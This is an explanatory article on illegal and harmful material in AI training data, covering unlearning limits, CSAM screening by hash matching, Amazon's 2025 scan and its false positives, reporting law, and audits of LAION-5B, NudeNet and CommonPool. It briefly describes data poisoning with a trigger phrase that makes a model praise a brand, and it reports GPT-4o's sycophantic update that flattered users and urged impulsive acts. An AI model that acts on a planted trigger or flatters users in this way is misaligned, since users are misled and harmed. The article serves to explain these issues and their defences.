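# Illegal and harmful content in AI training data: curation, legal compliance and model safety

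## Training data, and what counts as illegal or harmful in it

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns, such as text, images, computer code and people's ratings of earlier model answers. Developers of the largest models gather trillions of words, much of it from the public internet, and no one reads more than a small fraction of it before training. Some of this material is illegal to possess, and some comes from pirate sites or leaks of private records. Some is lawful and available in any university library but would help someone trying to build a weapon.

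Training data raises two concerns that people often conflate. A developer can break the law by copying or keeping certain material, whatever the finished model does. Training on some material can also make a model more dangerous, even if the material is legal.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of what they trained on, and these summaries give some idea of the scale. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images. Someone reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need over 50,000 years to read that much text.

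### How a model learns

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and large models have billions or trillions of weights. An algorithm sets these weights rather than a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the basic step as adjusting the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that its performance improves.

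Pretraining is the first and largest stage. For a text model, it consists of predicting the next token. If the training text reads "water boils at 100 degrees", the model receives "water boils at 100" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave "degrees" the probability $p$, its penalty is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next piece of text. This continues for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the style of its training data, including the unpleasant parts of that data.

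Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company fine-tunes its base models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. These scores are training data just as documents are, and flawed scores can teach a model bad habits even when the dataset contains no objectionable text.

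In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning generated by its large model R1. Distillation is popular because it is cheap, but it makes the student's developer dependent on the teacher's training data, which the developer may know very little about.

### Why nobody can take a document back out

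A developer who finds an illegal image in a dataset before training can delete the file. This is no longer possible after training, because each training example slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, and each weight is shaped by a great many examples. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) state that there is no way to find and cleanly delete one training example from a model's weights.

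A developer can remove the example from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" of machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the influence of specific data from trained models. It is very expensive, since a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Much early work on unlearning grew out of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though whether that right extends to trained models is still in dispute. If thousands of people each asked for erasure, a developer could batch the requests but would still have to retrain repeatedly. Some researchers tried to reduce the cost by splitting the training data into shards, so that a deletion would mean retraining only the part of the model that had used the deleted item. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a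 survey of the field, even partial retraining costs too much for models with billions or trillions of weights.

Retraining also may not stop a model from producing content like the material removed from its dataset, because models generalise beyond the particular items they learned from. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spider-Man. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character and retrain, and the new model might still draw something that looks like him. Individual pictures can be found and removed, but the idea of Spider-Man is spread across comics, reviews, party costumes and jokes.

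Developers often settle for suppression, which stops the model from producing unwanted content without removing the knowledge behind it. Output filters do this, and so do many training methods called unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible results from weakest to strongest. At the weakest level, the model no longer gives the unwanted answer to ordinary questions, but a clever prompt may still bring it out. In the middle, the stored knowledge is weaker but not gone. The strongest result is true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker who has the model's weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Nobody yet has a reliable way to achieve this, so the best chance to deal with bad material is before training, which is why developers put so much effort into screening tools.

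### How bad material gets in

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Anthropic runs one named ClaudeBot, and says that it follows site owners' published instructions to crawlers "where appropriate" and does not bypass paywalls or passwords. These rules govern which pages the crawler may access, but they don't screen what open pages contain. If someone posts a former partner's address and phone number on a public forum, for example, a crawler can save them.

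Developers also use datasets compiled by others. Anthropic names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share their work. Using these collections saves a lot of work, but the developer inherits the choices of whoever compiled them. A team might download a set of 100,000 books and later learn that the books came from a pirate site.

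Buying data is often safer, but a purchase can include material that the seller should not have passed on, or that the people concerned never expected to be shared outside the company. After the American carrier Spirit Airlines shut down in May 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for its emails, chats and documents with a $10 million bid (Bomey, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). The flight attendants' union went to court, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google then agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug-test results, disciplinary records and identity documents, to remove identifying details from the rest, and to let an independent assessor check the result. A judge approved the sale on those terms in November (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, 2026). Failed startups are also selling their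 old emails and Slack messages to help build simulated workplaces, where AI agents practise office tasks by reinforcement learning, according to Gizmodo, which cites a report by Forbes.

Users also supply training data. Anthropic says that it may train on chats and coding sessions when a person sends feedback, for example with the thumbs-up button, or otherwise agrees to it. A doctor who has agreed to training and pastes a patient's notes into a chat for a summary may have handed over a record the doctor had no right to share. Ratings collected the same way raise a different problem, because a user can rate a wrong answer highly for being pleasant.

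Text written by other models, called synthetic data, makes up a growing share of training data. Anthropic's summary lists language models, speech-to-text models and models that handle images among its sources, including some of Anthropic's own unreleased models. If a model producing synthetic data invents a court case and cites it confidently, a model trained on that data learns the case as fact and may also learn to invent things.

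The remaining route is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately publishes pages for crawlers to collect in order to influence a model. For example, an attacker might publish a few hundred pages about home repairs in which an odd, made-up phrase always comes just before praise for one brand of paint. A human reader would ignore the phrase, but the attacker hopes that a model trained on the pages will learn the association and repeat it whenever a user types the phrase. Researchers have run experiments to measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

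Outsiders can see most of this only in outline. Anthropic's summary describes the websites the company crawled by broad type, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and by domain endings such as .com and .org. Its one sentence on removing illegal content mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, criticises the company for describing its training data only at a high level.

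### What a model knows, what it can do, and what it tends to do

Whether a piece of data makes a model "less safe" depends on what it changes in the model, and it might change at least three things.

Knowledge is information stored in the model's weights that some prompt could bring out, such as the boiling point of a solvent. Capability is what the model can accomplish, such as planning a series of laboratory steps and correcting the plan when one of them fails. A model may hold many facts about chemistry and still be poor at this kind of planning. Tendency is what the model is inclined to do when it could respond in several ways, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, flatters the user, or admits that it does not know. Researchers usually call this "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it "*tends*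 to do".

A system can be capable of doing a task well and still do it badly. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or sex. The bias makes its allocations unfair or inefficient even though it could have produced good ones, so teaching it more about scheduling would not help.

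They also argue that the two need different mathematics. In the standard model of a test, the chance of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ a number for how sharply the task separates strong from weak, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

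$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ is between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average), and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A timid system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, and both earn less on average than they would from the 50% chance. Caution about dangerous topics can likewise be too weak or too strong. A model that refuses every question about viruses, for example, can't help a student nurse who needs to learn about them.

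Regulators have adopted this distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models says providers must look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to make things up.

Training data can affect any of the three, and a remedy for one may not change the others. For example, training a model to decline questions about explosives changes its tendency to answer them, but the model still has the knowledge, which is the bottom rung of the ladder described above, and anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it.

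### Is it lawful, and does it make the model less safe?

Images of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material or CSAM, are illegal to possess in most countries, so having even one in a collection of a billion files is unlawful there before any training begins. Its effect on safety depends on the model. An image generator that learns from such pictures may become better able to produce more of them, though it is hard to say how much difference one file in a billion would make. If the developer is training a text-only model and the program skips image files, the photograph has no effect on the model, but the developer still possesses it. Bogen and colleagues single out CSAM as a case where removal from the training data may be necessary but not sufficient. The Spider-Man problem also applies here, because a generator can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

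A gardening manual from a pirate site is lawful to read, and the legal problem is how the developer got it. *Is It Legal for AI to Train on Your Data?* (2026), a lay guide from The AI Downside, a website critical of AI, says that in American cases so far, training itself has mostly been accepted as fair use, while companies have been punished for how they obtained their copies. Its example is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The piracy makes no difference to safety, because a bookshop copy with the same words, used at the same point in the same training run, would produce the same weights. The rights-holders' case, however, does not rest on safety. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI's Piracy Problem*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby for copyright owners, objects to building a business on stolen goods, and that objection would stand even if every resulting model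 were harmless.

Personal data can also be unlawfully obtained or used, but unlawful personal data is more likely to be harmful as well. For example, a model that has memorised a person's medical history might output it to somebody else.

A developer with a licence may have every right to train on a peer-reviewed paper about designing novel viruses that a journal sells openly. But the paper could also add to what a model can explain to someone with bad intentions. How much it adds depends on the model's other knowledge and abilities, because one paper is of little use without the skill to apply it, and a capable model might piece together much of the same content from textbooks. Removing the paper also has a downside, because vaccine researchers would want a model trained on it.

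The last example involves users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and within days began to withdraw it. The updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Among several changes, OpenAI had added the clicks as a new score in reinforcement learning. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

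Those clicks affected how the model tended to behave. Nobody has suggested that they were illegal to collect, and they contained no dangerous knowledge, so a filter that searches training data for criminal images or weapons research would have found nothing in the ratings to remove. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

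## How developers screen data before training

Developers screen pretraining data mostly with software. They usually start with checks that need little computation and rule out whole websites, then run more intensive checks on individual files. People review only a tiny share of the result. Companies publish little about how they do this. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is a detailed public guide, but it covers only steps for keeping CSAM out of AI models. Thorn is a nonprofit that supplies detection tools to companies, so it has some interest in their scanning more.

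### Sources, blocklists and duplicates

Thorn's first recommendation is that developers avoid sources known to contain CSAM and keep a written record of how they checked the others. A team that trains only on textbooks and licensed news photographs will encounter very few illegal images, but it will have much less data than a team that crawls the web. Even well-known collections can lead to CSAM. LAION-5B, a public index of web images, turned out to include links to it.

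Crawlers can use blocklists of web addresses to skip listed pages without downloading them. Thorn points developers to lists kept by Interpol and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. The lists cover only addresses that somebody has already reported, and a site can quickly move to a new address. They also help little with a large photo-sharing site that has one illegal picture among millions of legal ones, because blocking the whole site would exclude the legal pictures too.

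Developers then remove duplicates. They find exact copies by comparing fingerprints of the files, and near copies by measuring how many short runs of words two documents share. Removing these copies saves computing time and reduces memorisation, since a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. If forty websites carry the same leaked medical record, this step might leave only one copy. It doesn't remove that last copy, or a record that appeared on only one site.

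### Hash matching

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, keeps hashes of known CSAM, so a company can check its files against the list without holding the original pictures. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, describes hash matching as the main technology used against CSAM because offenders often share the same files repeatedly.

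An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match by saving a picture at slightly lower quality. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Microsoft's PhotoDNA first converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, which removes differences in colour and size. Facebook published the code for its perceptual hash, PDQ, which makes it easier to describe in full.

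According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's algorithms, PDQ averages small patches of the image and then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. The result is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Each number above the grid's median becomes a 1 and each of the others becomes a 0, giving a hash of 256 bits. To compare two hashes $x$ and $y$, the software counts the positions where they differ:

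$$d(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|x_i-y_i|$$

A distance of 0 means that the algorithm produces the same bits for both pictures. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places. The developer picks a threshold $t$ and flags every file whose distance from some entry on the list is $t$ or less.

If cropping a known abuse picture and adding a border changes 40 bits of its hash, a threshold of 30 bits would miss the altered copy, but a threshold of 50 would catch it. The looser threshold would also flag any harmless picture whose hash is within 50 bits of an entry on the list, which is more likely when the list has millions of entries. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) measured this trade-off for software that scans pictures on people's phones. A larger threshold improved detection of altered copies,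 but at 0.325 (about 83 of PDQ's 256 bits) the software flagged 1% of harmless images. Apple's original design for its own CSAM detection used the strictest threshold, accepting only identical hashes.

Hash matching cannot reliably detect new abuse images at any threshold, whether they are photographs or the output of an AI model, because an image is not on any list until an investigator finds it, confirms what it shows and adds its hash. A looser threshold finds more altered copies of known files, but it also flags more harmless images, and it would catch a new abuse image only by chance.

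### Keyword lists and classifiers

Keyword lists are the simplest check on text. A program discards or flags any page that contains certain words, or too many of them. This catches pages that use explicit terms but misses misspellings, code words and languages the list doesn't cover. It also removes plenty of useful text. A list that includes "breast" will catch cancer advice and chicken recipes along with some pornography. Court judgments and survivors' accounts of abuse use many of the same words as the material developers want to exclude.

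A classifier can use more of the context. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it then scores each new item by how likely it is to be harmful. Unlike hash matching, it can flag a photograph that nobody has reported, or instructions for a weapon in wording that no one has used before. It makes most of its mistakes on material unlike its training examples. For instance, a classifier trained on English forum posts may be poor at spotting grooming in Tagalog.

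Thorn's guide uses two standard measures of such tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful items that the tool flags. Lowering the score at which developers flag an item usually raises recall but lowers precision.

Thorn advises developers of open-source image, video and audio generators to keep material depicting children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful pornography may be able to combine the two. Most of this material is legal and therefore not on any list of illegal hashes, so classifiers are the only practical way to find it. The developer needs one classifier for sexual content and another for children, and the second will struggle to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. To measure how much any such filtering changes the finished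 model, researchers have to train models with and without it.

### What a human reviewer can find

Checking a random sample by hand is a good way to find common faults, such as a batch of garbled pages, but a poor way to find rare ones. If one file in a million is illegal, a reviewer who looks at 10,000 random files has about a 1% chance of seeing any illegal files. A reviewer who found none could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In a collection of 5 billion files, about 1.5 million could still be illegal.

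Reviewers' time is better spent on files that software has already flagged. Checking these files separates correct flags from false alarms, though it doesn't catch files the software missed. The work is slow, and with CSAM it is also distressing, so it is tempting to skip it when software flags hundreds of thousands of files.

### Amazon's 2025 scan

In 2025 Amazon scanned what it describes only as "billions" of items of public web data that it had gathered for training its own models. The software flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible CSAM. Amazon removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC. Its staff later reviewed the flagged items, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) to be false positives. Amazon then retracted its reports of the false positives. Amazon (2026) repeated these figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of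 the Senate Judiciary Committee, who was investigating how eight technology companies report child exploitation.

The false alarms were partly deliberate. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company compared files with hashes of known CSAM and chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Bloomberg revealed the scan in a January 2026 investigation, which The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

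When cleaning a training set, it is reasonable to discard some harmless pictures to avoid keeping illegal ones. Losing a million harmless pictures out of billions has almost no effect on a model, while keeping an illegal one is serious. Reports to NCMEC are different because somebody has to act on them. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, NCMEC's system for receiving these reports, told Bloomberg that Amazon's contained almost nothing about where the material came from. NCMEC could not trace it or get it taken down, and police had nothing to investigate. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, a summary of NCMEC's complaints from April, none of Amazon AI Services' 1.1 million reports were actionable.

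In January, Amazon said it didn't have the details because of how it sourced the data. By April it had found web addresses for confirmed files, "where available", and sent them to NCMEC, so at least some of the missing information was evidently recoverable.

Amazon was more careful with its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, where people verified the hash matches. The service reported 21,437 images in 2025. By August 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon had also begun having people review material found on the public web before reporting it, and was including the files and their source addresses. This lets the company keep a loose threshold for removing files while applying a much stricter test before reporting them.

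### Why almost every flag was wrong

The software was probably right about nearly every file it scanned, even though 99.60% of the files it flagged were false positives. CSAM is very rare in ordinary web data, so a small error rate can produce far more false positives than correct detections.

Amazon has not given the exact number of files, so assume for the sake of the sum that it scanned 5 billion. Nearly all of these would have been clean, and the software wrongly flagged 1,093,671 of them, or about one in 4,600. On clean files it was therefore right about 99.98% of the time. But it found a confirmed illegal file only once in every 1.1 million files, so false alarms outnumbered real finds by 250 to 1. The precision comes straight from Amazon's own counts and does not depend on the assumption:

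$$\frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047}\approx 0.4\%$$

More generally, if a fraction $\pi$ of the files is illegal, the tool flags a fraction $r$ of those (its recall), and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the clean files, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, false positives can outnumber correct flags even if $f$ is very small. A suspect's computers might hold a million files, of which one in a hundred is illegal ($\pi = 0.01$). If the same software found all 10,000 illegal files, it would also flag about 217 clean ones, and 98% of its flags would be right.

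Amazon would have needed a false-alarm rate 250 times lower, without losing any real finds, for even half of its flags on the web data to be correct. A stricter threshold might achieve that, but it would miss altered copies. The looser setting in the study of phone scanning would have been far worse, because flagging 1% of 5 billion files would have produced 50 million reports.

Human review was feasible here. At ten seconds a file, one person would have needed about 3,050 hours to check every flag, which is unpleasant work but manageable for a company of Amazon's size. Even a random sample of 1,000 flagged files would have exposed the problem. It would have contained about four correctly flagged files, and one reviewer could have checked it in an afternoon.

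The count of 4,376 leaves out known files altered beyond the threshold and nearly all abuse images that were not on the list, so it is not an estimate of how much CSAM was in the data.

### How the reports became a "flood" of AI-generated images

NCMEC counts reports that companies mark as connected with generative AI. It counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In July 2025 the *New York Times* published the new figure under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The next day it added in a correction that the total also included attempts to create such material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The corrected description was still wrong for most of the reports, because about 380,000 came from Amazon, which told Bloomberg that none of its reports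 involved AI-generated material.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, traced the mistake partly to NCMEC's reporting form in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, a tick means that the file itself is believed to be AI-generated, but companies also tick the box when a user asks a chatbot for CSAM or when they find an old photograph in training data. Pfefferkorn had interviewed NCMEC about this early in 2025 and says it already knew that companies used the box in different ways. She calculated that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated abuse imagery. By then, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article as evidence that such imagery was proliferating.

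NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow more detailed reports. It also put much of the blame on Amazon, saying that a better form would help only if companies filled it in, and that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Both complaints seem fair, since Amazon could have explained the reports in a sentence and NCMEC published a startling total without breaking it down.

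In her original letter, Pfefferkorn treated all 380,000 reports as known CSAM because Amazon had not yet released its false-positive rate of 99.60%. If that rate held throughout the year, only about 1,500 of the reports were known CSAM.

Her conclusion that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume" also needs some qualification. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published two months later, counts more than 1.5 million AI-linked reports for all of 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them. The report divides the rest as follows.

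| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025, excluding Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as chat-based grooming | about 3,000 |
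| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

The 7,000 reports in the second row are few compared with the headline total, but the 145,000 reports of people altering abuse files are serious, and nobody knows what the last row contains. The 12,000 reports in the first row are also puzzling. That number is small only compared with a million, yet McNulty had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon made only "a handful" of training-data reports.

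These reports reached a system already under strain. Shehan (2026), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, put the year's total at more than 21.3 million reports of every kind, and Amazon's scan accounted for roughly one in twenty of them.

### The duty to report, and no duty to search

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent CSAM offence to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or $600,000 if it has fewer. Fines for repeat failures can reach $1 million. In the U.S. Code (2022), the maximum for a first failure was $150,000. The provider must also preserve the contents of its report securely for a year, so a developer that reports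 an image has to remove it from the training set but keep a secure copy.

Section 2258A does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences (subsection (f)). Congress amended the section again in December 2025, but according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it changed only the rules on what NCMEC passes to law enforcement.

This gives developers a reason not to scan their training data. A developer that never scans will rarely have actual knowledge of CSAM in its data, and so will have nothing to report, while one that scans and finds CSAM can be fined for not reporting it. The section sets no penalty for reporting harmless pictures by mistake, and it leaves the details in a report to the provider's "sole discretion". A company worried about the fine therefore has good reason to over-report and to include too little detail in its reports.

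The duty may not cover every developer. Thorn's guide says that it applies to providers of electronic communication or remote computing services, and advises companies to ask a lawyer whether they qualify. The answer might differ between a firm that runs a public chatbot and a small laboratory that only trains models.

### Voluntary promises and what other developers disclose

Developers have promised to do more than § 2258A requires. In April 2024, Thorn (2024) and All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit, announced commitments that Amazon calls the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse. The first companies to sign included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn's later list of signatories also includes Amazon and Invoke, which makes image-generation software.

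The principles cover the development, release and maintenance of models. Signatories promise to source training data responsibly, to detect and remove CSAM from it, and to report any "confirmed" CSAM to the authorities. They also promise to test whether their models can produce abuse imagery, as far as the law allows. Stability AI says its working group agreed to publish yearly progress updates from 2025.

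These commitments are useful, and Amazon's scanning shows that it took at least one of them seriously, but its million unconfirmed reports show that it followed another only loosely. Invoke AI's reports were little better. NCMEC found no usable location information in any of the 2,838 that the company sent in 2025. No regulator enforces the principles, so the pressure on Amazon to improve came from journalists, NCMEC and a Senate committee.

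Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and had found and reported possible CSAM. Meta said that it scans too, but would not comment on whether it had found any. Anthropic said that it scans and had not reported any CSAM from its training data. That could mean that its data was cleaner than Amazon's, or that it scanned fewer images or used a stricter matching threshold. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need the number of files scanned, the threshold and the results of human review. Amazon has published the results of its human review, but has described the number of files scanned only as "billions".

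## What audits of public datasets have found

Amazon reported its figures itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count. But some large datasets are public, and independent researchers have searched several of them for abuse images, personal documents and hateful text.

The best-known audit concerns LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION released in 2022. The dataset is a table of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, drawn from Common Crawl. The captions come from "alt text", the descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who can't see them. The table doesn't contain the pictures themselves, so a developer who wants to train on it runs a program that downloads each one from its original address. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

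### How researchers searched LAION-5B

In 2023 the AI researcher Alex Champandard found a caption in LAION-5B that seemed to describe child abuse, and alerted the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined hash matching, a classifier and a search for similar images. US law doesn't let most researchers look at CSAM, even to confirm what it is, so the team had to count the images without seeing them.

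Thiel explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with the links that LAION's software had scored as most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA, which fetched the pictures itself, so they never reached Stanford's computers. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff could look at the pictures and discard false matches.

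To find more such images, the team then checked the pictures whose embeddings were closest to those of each confirmed image. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a picture, and pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one portion of the dataset led to 2,773 further candidates. A classifier from Thorn picked out likely abuse images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, and C3P reviewed the highest-scoring ones.

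404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. That is about one validated image for every 5.8 million links. Because the images were so rare, the team searched where it expected to find them instead of sampling at random.

LAION had tried to keep child abuse images out. Its filter used a model to classify what each picture showed and compared the result with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel thought some of the terms were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal concept that image models are poor at recognising. He told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while building the dataset.

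### Why the count is a floor

Thiel's report calls its figure a "significant undercount" for four reasons. Lists of known abuse images are incomplete. Many links had stopped working before the team could check them. The team had no access to the pictures LAION had originally processed. The search also relied on LAION's scores for explicit content, so it could miss an abuse image that LAION's software had wrongly scored as harmless.

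Dead links are the easiest of these to quantify. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked. If the dead links were as likely as the live ones to have led to CSAM, the true count would be $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times the observed count. Thiel expected the dead links to be more likely to have led to CSAM, since people work to get abuse images taken offline. His "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

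LAION (2024) matched the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, along with others from Thiel, and found 2,236 suspect links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION calls this total a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes estimates of many thousands.

The new count improves on Stanford's in one respect, because LAION had computed hashes of the pictures in early 2023 and could recognise a file even if its link had since died. But 2,236 is an upper limit only for unaltered copies of files that those organisations already knew about. Thiel gave LAION 3,114 hashes, which produced only 1,714 matches, so LAION's method apparently missed some files that Stanford had flagged.

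### Removing links without publishing a list of them

On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that EU data protection law required such data to be deleted immediately. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

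Publishing a corrected version was difficult because, if LAION had removed only the links to child abuse images, anyone with the old version could have identified those links by comparing the two. Thiel began the project hoping to clean the dataset but came to doubt that anyone could do it safely.

LAION responded by removing far more links than it needed to. It first deleted the 2,236 matches using only hashes, so that nobody had to open a link. It then deleted links that scored above 0.95 for explicit content, on a scale from 0 to 1, if their captions also contained suspicious keywords suggested by child-protection organisations. In total, it removed about 65 million links, of which roughly one in 29,000 was a match. A stricter version removes every link that scores above 0.45, or about 176 million links.

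LAION also removed all 399 links to pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children, though it could confirm this for only some of them.

LAION released both versions in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. They exclude the links to suspected CSAM that LAION's partners could identify as of July 2024, but may still contain others. LAION concluded that automatic filters are not reliable enough on their own and advised other dataset builders to get hash lists from child-protection organisations.

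### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) itself later audited NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to build software that detects explicit pictures. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), the charity reported nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims.

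That is about one image in a thousand, a rate thousands of times higher than Stanford's for LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because C3P counted a broader category and could look at the pictures, but most of the difference probably comes from the sources. LAION-5B draws on the whole web, where most pictures are of things like shoes and kitchens, while NudeNet concentrates on nudity. C3P's figure is also a minimum, because C3P looked only for abuse images it already had on record.

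The NudeNet dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) sent the site a removal notice, and the images it identified are no longer available there. C3P also found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. Many of the researchers had presumably never opened the dataset, and some were probably trying to make the internet safer.

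### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a successor to LAION-5B, with 12.8 billion image links and captions from the same kind of source. Its curators warned that it very likely contained sensitive data and supplied a tool that blurs faces as images download. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such precautions had worked.

In one audit, researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of a public dataset, or 12.8 million samples, and extracted any text in the pictures. They then used software to search the text and captions for names, card numbers and other personal details. Many of the matches were wrong, often because random strings of digits were flagged as identity numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving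 licences, passports and US social security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

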